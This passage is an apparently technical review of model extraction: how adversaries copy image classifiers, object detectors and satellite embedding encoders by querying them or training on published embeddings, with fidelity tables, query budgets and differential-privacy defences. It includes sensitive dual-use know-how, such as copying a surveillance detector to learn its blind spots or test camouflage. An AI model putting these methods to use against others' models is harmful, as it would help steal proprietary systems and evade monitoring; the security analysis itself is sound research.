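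In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave the less likely labels more influence on training by raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With their setting of T = 1.5, the three scores become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

A bare label from a classifier with 21 categories, as in the UC-Merced dataset, carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A model with only two labels reveals at most 1 bit per bare label, but up to about 10 bits per score if it returns three decimal places. The real amounts are smaller, because a confident model returns nearly the same score for most images. Segmentation models reveal much more per query. For a tile of 600 by 600 pixels, the size Google used for its building detector, the model returns 360,000 pixel labels, although neighbouring pixels mostly have the same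 label.

Hiding some of the scores may not help the owner much. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier with 1,000 possible labels, and the surrogate matched it about equally well whether the target returned all 1,000 scores or only the five highest. Hiding every score and returning only a label helps more. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) cites an attack that used 100,000 unrelated photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The surrogate was 88.2 per cent accurate when it learned from scores and 53.6 per cent accurate when it learned from labels.

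### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims. Accuracy is the share of images the surrogate gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. A functionally equivalent surrogate gives the same output as the target for every possible input, including images no camera would take.

A company that wants to sell a cheaper version of the service only needs its copy to be accurate, but an adversary who wants to know what a monitoring system overlooks needs fidelity, meaning a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

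As an illustration, take 1,000 tiles and two models that decide whether each tile contains a building.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 870 | 50 | 920 |
| Target wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The surrogate's accuracy is 90 per cent. With only two possible labels, the models must give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on the 870 tiles both get right and the 50 both get wrong, so fidelity is 92 per cent. With more labels, they could give different wrong answers, and fidelity could be as low as 87 per cent.

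A fidelity of 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated models with these accuracies would agree on about 84 per cent of tiles if their mistakes were independent. The surrogate is also a poor guide to the target's mistakes. The target shares only half of the surrogate's 100 mistakes, and the surrogate correctly classifies 30 of the 80 tiles that the target gets wrong, so an adversary who studied the copy would not find those 30.

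Oliynyk and colleagues found the same weakness in real surrogates. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets, then copied each one using 45,000 images from the original dataset, only the labels it returned, and a surrogate with the same architecture.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity of the copy | Agreement where the target is right | Agreement where the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
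| SimpleNet, a small classifier | 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

Accurate models are easier to copy because correct answers follow patterns that any good model can learn from the images, while many mistakes are accidents of one model's training. Fidelity levelled off close to the target's own accuracy. Improving a detector therefore makes it easier to copy, though its remaining mistakes may stay fairly well hidden.

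Chance also limits fidelity, because networks start from random parameters and see their training images in random order. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same surrogate repeatedly on the same answers from a classifier of clothing pictures, with fresh random choices each time. The resulting models agreed on 93.4 per cent of test images, but on only 67.1 per cent of pictures altered to fool the target. The 93.4 per cent figure is specific to that task, since Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8 per cent on another. The drop on altered pictures suggests that a surrogate is a less reliable copy for an adversary testing camouflage than its overall fidelity implies.

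### Why exact copies are rare

Functional equivalence calls for a different method, because it requires solving for the target's parameters. Consider a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

The output is zero until x reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An adversary who raises x step by step can see where the line bends and how steeply it rises, which is enough to write down the whole function. But they cannot tell whether the parameters are 2, −1 and 3 or 4, −2 and 1.5, because both sets produce the same outputs. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat recovering identical parameters as impossible and recovering an equivalent function as the hardest realistic goal.

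Their attack finds such a bend for every unit in a network's hidden layer, then solves equations for the final layer. It works on networks with one hidden layer and needs the raw outputs at 64-bit precision, before the model turns them into probabilities. Image classifiers typically have many layers, and a service that rounds its scores to three decimal places would not provide that precision.

The same paper proves that some networks cannot be copied with a practical number of queries. A network only 3k units wide can be built to respond to as few as one in 256^k possible inputs with 8-bit pixels, and an attacker may have to find such an input by trial and error. When k is 10, that would take about 10²⁴ queries. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular satellite model is hard to copy, but it rules out a method that works quickly on every network.

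### Real and synthetic queries

Wang and Luan divide extraction into data-based attacks, which use existing images as queries, and data-free attacks, in which the adversary synthesises images and uses the target's answers to improve them.

An attacker who queries a model with real images gets a much better copy when those images resemble the target's own data. *MAZE* (2020) reports that when an existing attack queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, the surrogate reached 89 per cent of the target's accuracy. The surrogate reached only 52 per cent when the attacker used handwritten digits to query a classifier of clothing pictures.

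The paper's own attack needs no real images. A generator produces pictures, the target labels them, and the surrogate trains on the labelled pictures. To improve the generator, the adversary has to know how the target's scores would change if the pictures changed. With white-box access, the adversary could compute this directly. With black-box access, the adversary alters a picture slightly, submits it again and measures the difference. The surrogates reached more than 90 per cent of the accuracy of every target tested, but resubmitting altered pictures takes many extra queries. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, data-free attacks usually take millions of queries.

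Their own version took far fewer queries. Before querying the target, they generated 50,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 categories with Stable Diffusion and set aside 5,000 of them to check the surrogates. With 10,000 queries, chosen by active learning and answered only with labels, the surrogates reached a fidelity of 76 to 79 per cent. The attack is only loosely "data-free", because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a vast number of photographs. An adversary could try the same with GeoCore-9B, the satellite-image generator that Do and Kim trained, but nobody appears to have reported such an attack.

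The next table compares three sources of query images. The target is the ResNet-34 without pretraining, the surrogate is a pretrained ResNet-18, and the attacker picks the images at random. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories and is harder to classify.

| Queries | Fidelity with CIFAR-10 images | Fidelity with CINIC-10 images | Fidelity with synthetic images |
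|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

The CINIC-10 column is probably the closest to what an outsider with commercial satellite images could expect, because those images would show the right kind of scene but come from different places and sensors than the model's training images. The outsider may still do worse than these results, because CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10's own images and both collections come from ordinary cameras, while images from two satellite sensors could differ more.

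An attacker cannot measure these figures because they don't have the owner's test images. They can only test the surrogate on their own images, which can mislead them. With 1,000 synthetic queries, the surrogate matched the target on 91.2 per cent of the attacker's held-back synthetic images but on only 66.3 per cent of real CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 CINIC-10 queries, the attacker underestimated the surrogate's fidelity, measuring 67.7 per cent when the true figure was 71.5. An attacker who copied a satellite model with clean, cloudless tiles might also overestimate the copy's fidelity.

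### Query budget, architecture and pretraining

Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand queries. With CIFAR-10 images, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 added 8.5 percentage points of fidelity, and increasing it further to 45,000 added only 2.4. Active learning was unreliable with 5,000 queries or fewer, because the surrogate was still too poor a copy to use for choosing the most useful images. With 10,000 synthetic queries, active learning added 3.3 to 5.2 points.

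These query budgets are small for satellite services. Google's building tiles are 300 metres per side, so 10,000 of them cover 900 square kilometres, roughly the area of Berlin. A customer who ordered a building map of one large city would receive that many answers through normal use.

An adversary with many unlabelled images can use even fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which also trains the surrogate on its own predicted labels for images the adversary never submitted. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised fidelity from 53.6 to 88.8 per cent, and with 4,000 queries from 87.4 to 94.0 per cent. The adversary had all of the target's training images, without their labels, which is unrealistic if the target was trained on a secret archive. But unlabelled satellite images of many regions are free, so an adversary may still get part of the gain.

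Another of the team's methods trains the surrogate to predict how far each unlabelled photograph has been rotated, in steps of 90 degrees, which helps it learn the shapes of objects. This would probably help less with satellite tiles, because overhead images have no natural way up apart from the direction of the shadows.

Knowing the target's architecture mattered less than earlier work had suggested. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34 surrogate copied the ResNet-34 target with 78.7 per cent fidelity, while a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.5 per cent. With 45,000 images, the two were almost equal. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to match the surrogate's size to the amount and difficulty of their data, regardless of the target's architecture.

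Pretraining seems to matter more, at least when queries are scarce. Both ResNet surrogates had first trained on ImageNet, while SimpleNet started from random parameters. Against the same target, SimpleNet reached only 51.0 per cent with 1,000 queries, but 91.4 per cent with 45,000. SimpleNet is also a smaller network, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of pretraining and size.

These comparisons come from one team and one collection of small photographs, and results from different teams are hard to combine. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, because they relied on different assumptions about data, outputs and budgets.

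### Models built on public foundation models

A foundation model is a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. Adapting a public one to a new task takes the least computation when the developer freezes the downloaded part, or backbone, and trains only a new final layer. An adversary can download the same backbone and then needs to copy only the final layer.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested this with 5,000 queries that returned only a label, using ImageNet photographs unrelated to the target's own collection. The surrogate was always a ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters, and only its final layer was trainable. The targets also had frozen backbones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 are conventional networks, while the ViT models are transformers trained on a larger collection.

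| Target's backbone | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: fidelity | Indoor scenes: accuracy | Indoor scenes: fidelity | Caltech-256: accuracy | Caltech-256: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 73.2% | 54.7% | 40.2% | 67.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.6% | 75.4% | 51.5% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 56.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.4% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 49.7% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.6% | 94.3% | 87.4% | 60.5% | 94.1% | 62.9% |

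The accuracy columns show the target model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fidelity rises from 73.2 per cent for ResNet-18 to 94.3 per cent for ViT-L/16. Raj and Varma argue that a strong backbone already separates the categories before the owner adds anything, so the final layer contributes little and is easy to imitate.

Part of the difference must come from accuracy, since more accurate targets are easier to copy anyway. ResNet-101 and the transformer ViT-S/16 allow a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, where their accuracies are less than two points apart. The transformer was still easier to copy, by 6.9 points. On Caltech-256, which has 256 categories of objects, ResNet-101 was easier to copy, although the transformer was more accurate.

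The pattern weakened when the owner retrained every layer. Retraining made the conventional networks more accurate and much easier to copy, so they became about as easy to copy as the transformers. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was then 94.0 per cent for a ResNet-34 target and 91.1 per cent for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer.

Satellite developers have public backbones of their own, such as Prithvi-EO-2.0. No published test shows how easily an outsider can copy a detector built on one. The mathematics of a frozen backbone is simple enough to work through, however. Suppose an owner trains a single layer on AlphaEarth's 64 public numbers to give each place a probability p of being an airfield. Then

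log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₆₄e₆₄ + b

where e₁ to e₆₄ are the embedding and the owner's secret is the 64 weights w and the constant b. The adversary can look up the embedding of any place, so every score gives one equation in 65 unknowns. Scores for 65 suitably varied places are enough to solve for all of them and obtain a functionally equivalent copy.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* used this kind of equation-solving in 2016, and found that attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when the model returned only labels, without scores. Rounding the scores would also increase the number of queries needed. *From Models to Services* cites a similar attack on language models, which recovered the owner's final layer when the attacker knew the public model it was built on.

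The adversary has to find out which backbone the owner used. The same review describes a tool that distinguishes 42 language model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight exchanges. A satellite developer may already have named the backbone in a brochure or a scientific paper.

### Copying an object detector

Most object detectors delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one before returning their results, so the adversary never sees the full scores behind each box. The adversary has to treat the returned boxes as human-drawn labels and train an ordinary detector on them.

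Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, used 10,000 queries to copy detectors of everyday objects and of street scenes. They first chose 6,000 images by active learning from a public collection of the same general kind as the target's. For each box, they measured the surrogate's doubt about the category as

doubt = c × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest category scores and c is the surrogate's confidence that there is any object in the box. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.81c, and scores of 0.90 and 0.05 give about 0.02c. They multiplied this by a measure of how much the surrogate's candidate boxes disagreed about the object's position. The other 4,000 images came from web searches for categories that were rare in the first batch.

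The measure of success, mAP50, averages detection quality over all categories. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The copies reached between 65 and 85 per cent of the target's mAP50. A YOLOv5 detector of street objects scored 0.719, and its copy scored 0.579, or 80.5 per cent as much. A copy trained on randomly chosen images scored 0.505.

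Knowing the target's architecture again made little difference. On street scenes, a YOLOv5 surrogate copied a YOLOv7 target slightly better than a YOLOv7 surrogate did. Increasing the budget to 25,000 queries raised the best results to about 86 per cent. The copies also did better when the team tried to copy only the most common categories. An adversary interested in one kind of aircraft could likewise ignore the rest, though that kind may be rare.

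These percentages compare the two detectors' overall performance, not their fidelity, so they do not show whether both miss the same objects. One step in the method may also hide which objects the target misses. Li and colleagues ran the surrogate on each image at several sizes, and if it found an object every time, they added the object to the training labels even when the target had missed it. This improves the copy's detection but makes it less faithful to the target. An adversary who wanted to learn what the target overlooks would have to leave that step out.

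Unrelated images are nearly useless for copying a detector. An aircraft detector returns no boxes for a photograph of a cat, whereas a classifier has to assign some label, which reveals a little about how it works. Li and colleagues conclude that data-free methods designed for classifiers don't transfer to detectors, and that copying is harder where relevant images are secret. Commercial pictures of airfields are easy to buy, so the need for relevant images protects a detector of ordinary aircraft less than a detector of objects that appear only in classified imagery. Owners may also watch for suspicious queries or plant a watermark in the boxes the detector returns, as Koda (2024) proposes in *Bounding-box Watermarking*.

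### Copying a satellite service

No one appears to have published an experiment in copying an aerial, radar or hyperspectral model by querying it. Some studies of overhead imagery use the word "surrogate" for something other than a copied model. Xu and Ghamisi (2022) trained a ResNet18 as a stand-in for scene classifiers and used it to design misleading images. They took no information from the target classifiers, but the surrogate still helped to fool them, so an adversary can sometimes do without extraction.

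If a service accepts uploads, an adversary should be able to find realistic queries easily for some tasks. Sentinel-2 and the US Landsat programme provide free scenes of almost all the world's land. These would suit an attack on a land-cover or crop classifier, but they are too coarse for an attack on an aircraft detector, so the adversary would have to buy sharper images.

Models that use unusual wavelength bands are harder to copy. If a model expects 200 narrow bands from a hyperspectral sensor and the adversary's images have 13, the adversary has to invent the rest, and the model's outputs may not reflect how it treats real images. Radar models present the same problem, since a photograph cannot substitute for a radar image.

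Many services choose the imagery themselves. Subscribers to Planet's aircraft feed cannot submit altered or synthetic images, and they can use active learning to choose airfields but not individual images. But 100 airfields with one usable scene every three days would supply 10,000 image-and-answer pairs in about ten months, and every pair would match the target's sensor exactly. Losing control over the queries may therefore hinder an adversary less than expected.

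The detections also contain information that the adversary could not get from the images. Planet's labels came from sharper SkySat pictures, so someone who trains on its detections benefits indirectly from images they have never seen. Anyone who copied a model trained on labels from a classified sensor would benefit in the same way.

Hidden preprocessing can make a copied model less accurate. Suppose the service divides every pixel by the average brightness of the whole scene before it runs the model. The same hangar would then be darker in the model's input if the scene were snowy than if it were forested, and the answer could change. An adversary who trained a surrogate on separate tiles would see different answers for similar pictures and could not learn the reason. Someone who submits whole scenes has a better chance, because the surrogate can then learn the preprocessing and the model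 together.

Query limits don't apply to an adversary who copies a model from its published output, such as Google's Open Buildings map. But the adversary would need images with a resolution close to the 50 centimetres of Google's, and the dataset omits every detection that scored below Google's threshold. Most buildings stand for years, so an image from a different month would usually still match the map. A published list of aircraft positions would be much harder to use because aircraft move, so the adversary would need images from almost the same moment.

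## Copying a model from the embeddings it publishes

Google's Open Buildings map gives someone trying to copy its model one outline and one score for each building. A published map of embeddings contains much more information about the model that produced it, and in 2026 a researcher used such a map to imitate a closed Google model without querying it.

### What Google released and what it kept

The closed model is AlphaEarth Foundations, which summarises satellite observations of a place over a chosen period. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025) trained versions with about 1 billion and 480 million parameters, and chose the smaller because it was more efficient to run. Google ran it over nearly all the world's land and published the resulting embeddings under an open licence. The dataset has 64 numbers per year for each 10-metre pixel, and Stewart and colleagues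 list it as covering 2017 to 2025.

Google released AlphaEarth's embeddings but not the model. Anyone can look up the embedding of an airfield for 2023, but they cannot compute one for June 2023 alone, for an image from another satellite, or for an altered picture of the airfield. They also cannot retrain the model for a new task. *OlmoEarth* (2025), which describes an open satellite model from the Allen Institute for AI, compares retrained versions of that model with AlphaEarth's fixed embeddings because there was no AlphaEarth model available to retrain.

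Stewart and colleagues also list Embedded Seamless Data, a set of 30-metre embeddings for 2000 to 2024. Its developers, like AlphaEarth's, published the embeddings but kept the model proprietary.

A copier can learn much more from an embedding than from a label. A bare label from a classifier with 21 categories carries at most 4.4 bits, while an embedding of 64 one-byte numbers can carry up to 512. Neighbouring pixels often have similar embeddings, so a whole tile carries less than 512 bits per pixel, but still far more than a label.

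### How BetaEarth imitates AlphaEarth

In *BetaEarth* (2026), Mikolaj Czerkawski of Asterisk Labs trained a model to predict AlphaEarth's embeddings from free satellite images. He had no access to AlphaEarth's parameters and used a different design. This was open research, not an attack. Google's licence lets people reuse the embeddings if they give credit, which Czerkawski did, and he released BetaEarth's parameters under the same licence. He warned that publishing embeddings may carry risks of its own for developers who don't want to publish a model's parameters.

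The training data came from Major TOM, a community project that divides the world into a grid and collects free satellite images for the cells. Czerkawski used 62,489 cells, each 10.68 kilometres across. He set aside 6,248 to monitor training and 6,250 for the final test, which left 49,991 for training. The training cells contain at most 57 billion embeddings at 10 metres per pixel, about 4 per cent of the number needed to cover the world's land for one year.

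BetaEarth's main design takes four kinds of image or map for each cell:

- a Sentinel-2 image as the satellite recorded it, in nine wavelength bands
- a version of the Sentinel-2 image corrected for the effects of the atmosphere
- a Sentinel-1 radar image
- an elevation map

A separate network processes each input, and a final stage combines the results into 64 numbers per pixel. Most versions also use the day of the year to adjust the networks' intermediate results. This helps the model allow for the season, since a bare field in February may be green by June. The main design has 104.8 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as AlphaEarth.

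During training, an algorithm compares BetaEarth's output for each pixel with AlphaEarth's published embedding and reduces

loss = (1 − cos θ) + 0.1 × MSE

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings and MSE is the mean squared difference between their numbers. Asterisk Labs reports that training took only one to two days.

### Why a copy 28 degrees off can be useful

AlphaEarth scales each embedding to a length of 1, so an embedding is simply a direction in a space with 64 dimensions. For two such embeddings a and b,

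cosine similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄ = cos θ

Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and embeddings at right angles have a similarity of 0. BetaEarth's best versions averaged 0.886 in an early test on 200 cells. The *BetaEarth* page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, lists 0.883 for the full set of 6,250 test cells. Both figures correspond to an angle of about 28 degrees.

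| Version | Parameters | Cosine similarity | Angle | Land-cover accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match, needs all inputs | 104.8 million | 0.883 | 28° | 83.6% |
| Default, works with missing inputs | 104.8 million | 0.873 | 29° | 83.3% |
| Built on a large ready-made image model | 304 million | 0.873 | 29° | 84.0% |
| Built on a small ready-made image model | 24 million | 0.862 | 30° | 83.6% |
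| Ordinary colour image and date only | 26.3 million | 0.834 | 33° | 82.3% |
| AlphaEarth itself | 480 million | 1 | 0° | 85.6% |

An error of 28 degrees is less serious in 64 dimensions than on a flat page, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine similarity typically between −0.125 and 0.125. But chance is too low a baseline, because real landscapes have more in common than random directions do. BetaEarth's default version reaches a similarity of 0.541 from elevation alone.

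A small error in every dimension also does little harm to a simple classifier. Suppose a classifier detects forest by measuring how far an embedding points along one direction, with positive values meaning forest, and AlphaEarth's embedding of a pixel has a value of 0.3. An embedding 28 degrees away keeps 0.883 of that, or about 0.26. If the rest of the error is spread evenly over the other 63 dimensions, it shifts the value by only about 0.06 up or down, so the classifier will almost certainly still label the pixel as forest. A borderline pixel with a value of 0.03 would get the wrong sign about a third of the time. A copy can therefore match the target on clear cases but be unreliable on difficult ones.

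The default version's land-cover accuracy is 83.3 per cent, or 97 per cent of AlphaEarth's. Cosine similarity is closer to a measure of fidelity than accuracy is, and the two do not always rise together. The version with the highest accuracy has the joint second-highest similarity.

The 97 per cent figure comes from a test in which each version had its own land-cover classifier, trained on that version's embeddings. The test therefore shows that someone can build a good classifier on BetaEarth, but not that a classifier built on AlphaEarth would still work if it received BetaEarth's embeddings. Czerkawski's published results also lack a model of the same design trained on the same images without AlphaEarth's embeddings. Part of the 97 per cent probably does not depend on AlphaEarth, because land cover is fairly easy to recognise in Sentinel-2 images and some versions started from a ready-made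 image model.

Removing inputs from the default version can also show how much each contributes. Its similarity is 0.872 with all inputs, 0.854 without elevation, 0.848 without radar and 0.817 with only Sentinel-2 images. Leaving out the date lowers it more, to 0.773. Czerkawski suggests using the copy in this way to study AlphaEarth's sensitivities and biases. But these figures describe BetaEarth, which may compensate for a missing input differently from AlphaEarth.

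Timing explains some of the remaining error. BetaEarth works from a single date, while AlphaEarth's embeddings summarise a whole year. Averaging BetaEarth's predictions from four or more dates raised the similarity by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the type of landscape.

Unlike the published dataset, the copy also works on any Sentinel scene and on periods shorter than a year. Seth pointed out in *BetaEarth* (2026), a message to a research mailing list, that users can also retrain the copy for a new task, which is very hard to do with embeddings alone.

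### What the outputs cost to collect

Google first offered the embeddings only through Earth Engine, its online mapping service. The *OlmoEarth* team paid $290 to export about 102 million embeddings, in 100,000 crops of 32 by 32 pixels covering some 10,000 square kilometres. At the same rate, the 57 billion embeddings in BetaEarth's training cells would cost about $160,000, although larger blocks might be cheaper per pixel.

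That price was an obstacle for only a few months. Google released the embeddings in July 2025, and by November a community effort had made them freely available on Source Cooperative, a public data-sharing site, according to Element 84's *Exploring AlphaEarth embeddings* (2025). Czerkawski's training embeddings are also free to download as part of Major TOM.

### How much a smaller model can learn from embeddings

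Tessera, the open alternative to AlphaEarth, provides a cleaner measurement of how much a model can pass on through its embeddings. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters, the teacher, and then trained much smaller models, the students, to reproduce its embeddings. This is called distillation, and Czerkawski used the same basic method on AlphaEarth. The Tessera team scored each model on 15 mapping tasks, adjusting for what guessing would achieve.

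| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tessera v1 | – | 0.541 |
| AlphaEarth | 480 million | 0.560 |
| Smallest teacher, trained without distillation | 500 million | 0.572 |
| Student distilled from the largest teacher | 44 million | at least 0.593 |
| Largest teacher | 2 billion | 0.608 |

The student scored at most 0.015 points lower than its teacher, although it is about 45 times smaller. It also outscored the 500-million-parameter model, which learned from satellite data without a teacher. The team had trained 395 other models of up to 278 million parameters without distillation. The best of these only approached the scores of Tessera v1 and AlphaEarth, though many of the 395 had deliberately small training sets.

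Ball and colleagues trained each student model so that users can keep just the first 16 of the 128 numbers in its embedding. The shortened embedding retains about 92 per cent of the full one's performance.

An outsider should expect worse results, because Ball and colleagues distilled their own model. They could run the teacher on any data, give the student the same observations, and train it on embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Czerkawski had 64 rounded numbers per pixel and could not see which observations AlphaEarth had used. The Tessera result is best read as a rough upper limit on what a copier could achieve with a similar student.

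It also shows that a competitor may not need to copy the model. Both the teacher and the student outscored AlphaEarth, and neither was trained on its embeddings.

### Stealing an encoder through a service

An encoder is a model that turns images into embeddings, and some organisations run one on request. *Introducing OlmoEarth embeddings* (Johnson, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets customers compute and export embeddings from OlmoEarth. Nobody has a reason to steal that encoder, because its parameters are public, but a closed encoder behind a similar service would be a more attractive target.

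The attack works like the copying of a classifier, except that the surrogate learns to return the target's embeddings instead of its labels. The simplest loss is the angle between the two, as in BetaEarth. Another option is a contrastive loss, which also compares the surrogate's embedding with the target's embeddings of other images:

loss = −log [exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)], summed over all the images compared

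Here s₁ is the similarity between the surrogate's and the target's embeddings of the same image. The sum includes s₁ and the similarities between the surrogate's embedding of that image and the target's embeddings of the other images. τ controls how strongly the loss reacts when one of those other similarities is close to s₁. With s₁ = 0.8, τ = 0.1 and only one other image, the loss is about 0.007 if that image has a similarity of 0.3 and about 0.47 if it has a similarity of 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on images that the surrogate still confuses, such as two similar airfields.

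The adversary can also get more than one training example from each query. They submit an image once, make several slightly altered versions, and train the surrogate to give all of them the embedding the service returned. This works only if the target would have given the altered versions nearly the same embedding. Small changes in brightness might be safe, but rotation would be risky with satellite encoders like Prithvi, whose patch embeddings record how the pixels are arranged.

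An attacker who can query an embedding service knows exactly which image produced each embedding, unlike one who has only a published dataset. They can also submit images of rare objects, or alter one detail in an image and see how the embedding changes. But they pay for each query, and the owner can log what they submit. No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on a satellite embedding service, so BetaEarth is the closest evidence.

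An adversary could train detectors for aircraft, ships or crops on top of a stolen encoder, each with a small number of labels. The stolen encoder would also help the adversary copy another organisation's detector if that detector were a single layer on top of the same closed encoder. Solving exactly for the layer's weights requires exact embeddings, so an adversary with an approximate copy of the encoder would need more of the detector's scores and would end up with an approximate detector.

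### What the copy does not recover

Czerkawski's BetaEarth learned only from the embeddings that AlphaEarth produced after training, so it does not contain AlphaEarth's training set, which *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) puts at about 3 billion observations. Little of that set is secret, because the observations come mainly from public sources. If an agency had trained an encoder on classified images, a copy made from the encoder's embeddings would not include those images, but it could still benefit from what the encoder had learned from them. The embeddings themselves could also reveal other information, such as the approximate location of a site.

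The copy also lacks many of AlphaEarth's data sources. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* lists Landsat images and temperatures, long-wavelength radar, laser measurements from space, climate records, gravity measurements and text from Wikipedia, none of which BetaEarth uses directly. Some of these sources may matter less than the list suggests, because Brown and colleagues could use a source only as a target for AlphaEarth to predict during training. A copier can calculate an embedding without such a source, using only the inputs from which AlphaEarth made its prediction.

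When a missing source does affect the embedding, more training cannot fully make up for its absence. If two equally common kinds of forest look identical in BetaEarth's inputs but their AlphaEarth embeddings are 60 degrees apart, BetaEarth does best by predicting the direction halfway between them. It is then 30 degrees off for every pixel of either forest, so its average cosine similarity on those pixels cannot exceed 0.866.

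The average similarity barely reflects how well BetaEarth reproduces rare objects. If military shelters occupied one pixel in a million, BetaEarth could be completely wrong about all of them and its average would still round to 0.883. Training also gives every valid pixel the same weight, so it does little to correct errors on rare objects. The similarity scores vary considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.106, but Czerkawski does not report results for particular kinds of object. A copier interested in airfields or ports could train on more cells containing them, since the public dataset covers almost all of them worldwide.

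A copy may also go out of date. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (2026) cites embeddings from version 2.1 of the model. A new version could represent the same landscape with quite different numbers, and detectors built on its embeddings would then be unlikely to work with a copy of the old version.

An adversary can look up AlphaEarth's own embedding for any site in the public dataset, but would need a copy of the model to predict how that embedding would change if, for example, someone covered a runway with soil or painted a hangar roof. Czerkawski tested BetaEarth on real, unaltered landscapes. Jagielski and colleagues' classifier copies agreed with each other much less often on pictures altered to fool the target, so BetaEarth's average similarity may overstate how well it would predict AlphaEarth's response to camouflage.

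## Defences and what they cost

Czerkawski could build BetaEarth because Google had published detailed embeddings, but that detail also makes the embeddings useful to everyone else. Most defences involve a similar trade-off, because they either withhold information that honest customers also want or make the model less accurate. They also protect different secrets. A watermark can prove that someone copied the model, but it doesn't hide the training data, and hiding that data doesn't prevent copying.

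### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change a trained model. Training involves random choices, so the same images can produce many different models. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, describe a training method as differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probabilities of those models. For any set S of possible models,

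Pr(model is in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model is in S, trained without it) + δ

and the same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

This definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain every model that would lead the adversary to flag a particular tile as a member. The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

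TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If the adversary accepts a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and δ is zero, no test can find more than 0.27 per cent of members with ε = 1. The limit rises to 0.74 per cent with ε = 2 and 5.5 per cent with ε = 4. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000 and the limit is practically 100 per cent, so the guarantee is useless at this false positive rate.

The limit holds for any attack, including one nobody has invented yet. It also holds for an adversary who has stolen the parameters, because the definition covers the model itself as well as its answers.

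An owner can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much a model leaks. When Duong and colleagues attacked their centrally trained UC-Merced models with LiRA, they identified 8.71 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The ratio of these rates is 87.1, and its natural logarithm is about 4.5. If δ is zero, that training method therefore cannot satisfy a guarantee with an ε below about 4.5. This estimate is rough because the experiment had few non-members with which to measure such a low false positive rate. If the true rate had been 0.3 per cent, the lower limit on ε would have been 3.4. The federated methods that share only features had lower detection rates in the same experiment, but they come with no guarantee.

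### How training adds the noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that use it. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch of tiles and computes a separate gradient for each one. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the parameters.

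If a model has two parameters and a limit of 1 on gradient length, the algorithm shrinks a tile's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). If the noise in each number is typically 1 or more in size, someone who sees the noisy sum can't tell with any confidence whether that tile was in the batch. The final ε depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the training set in each batch.

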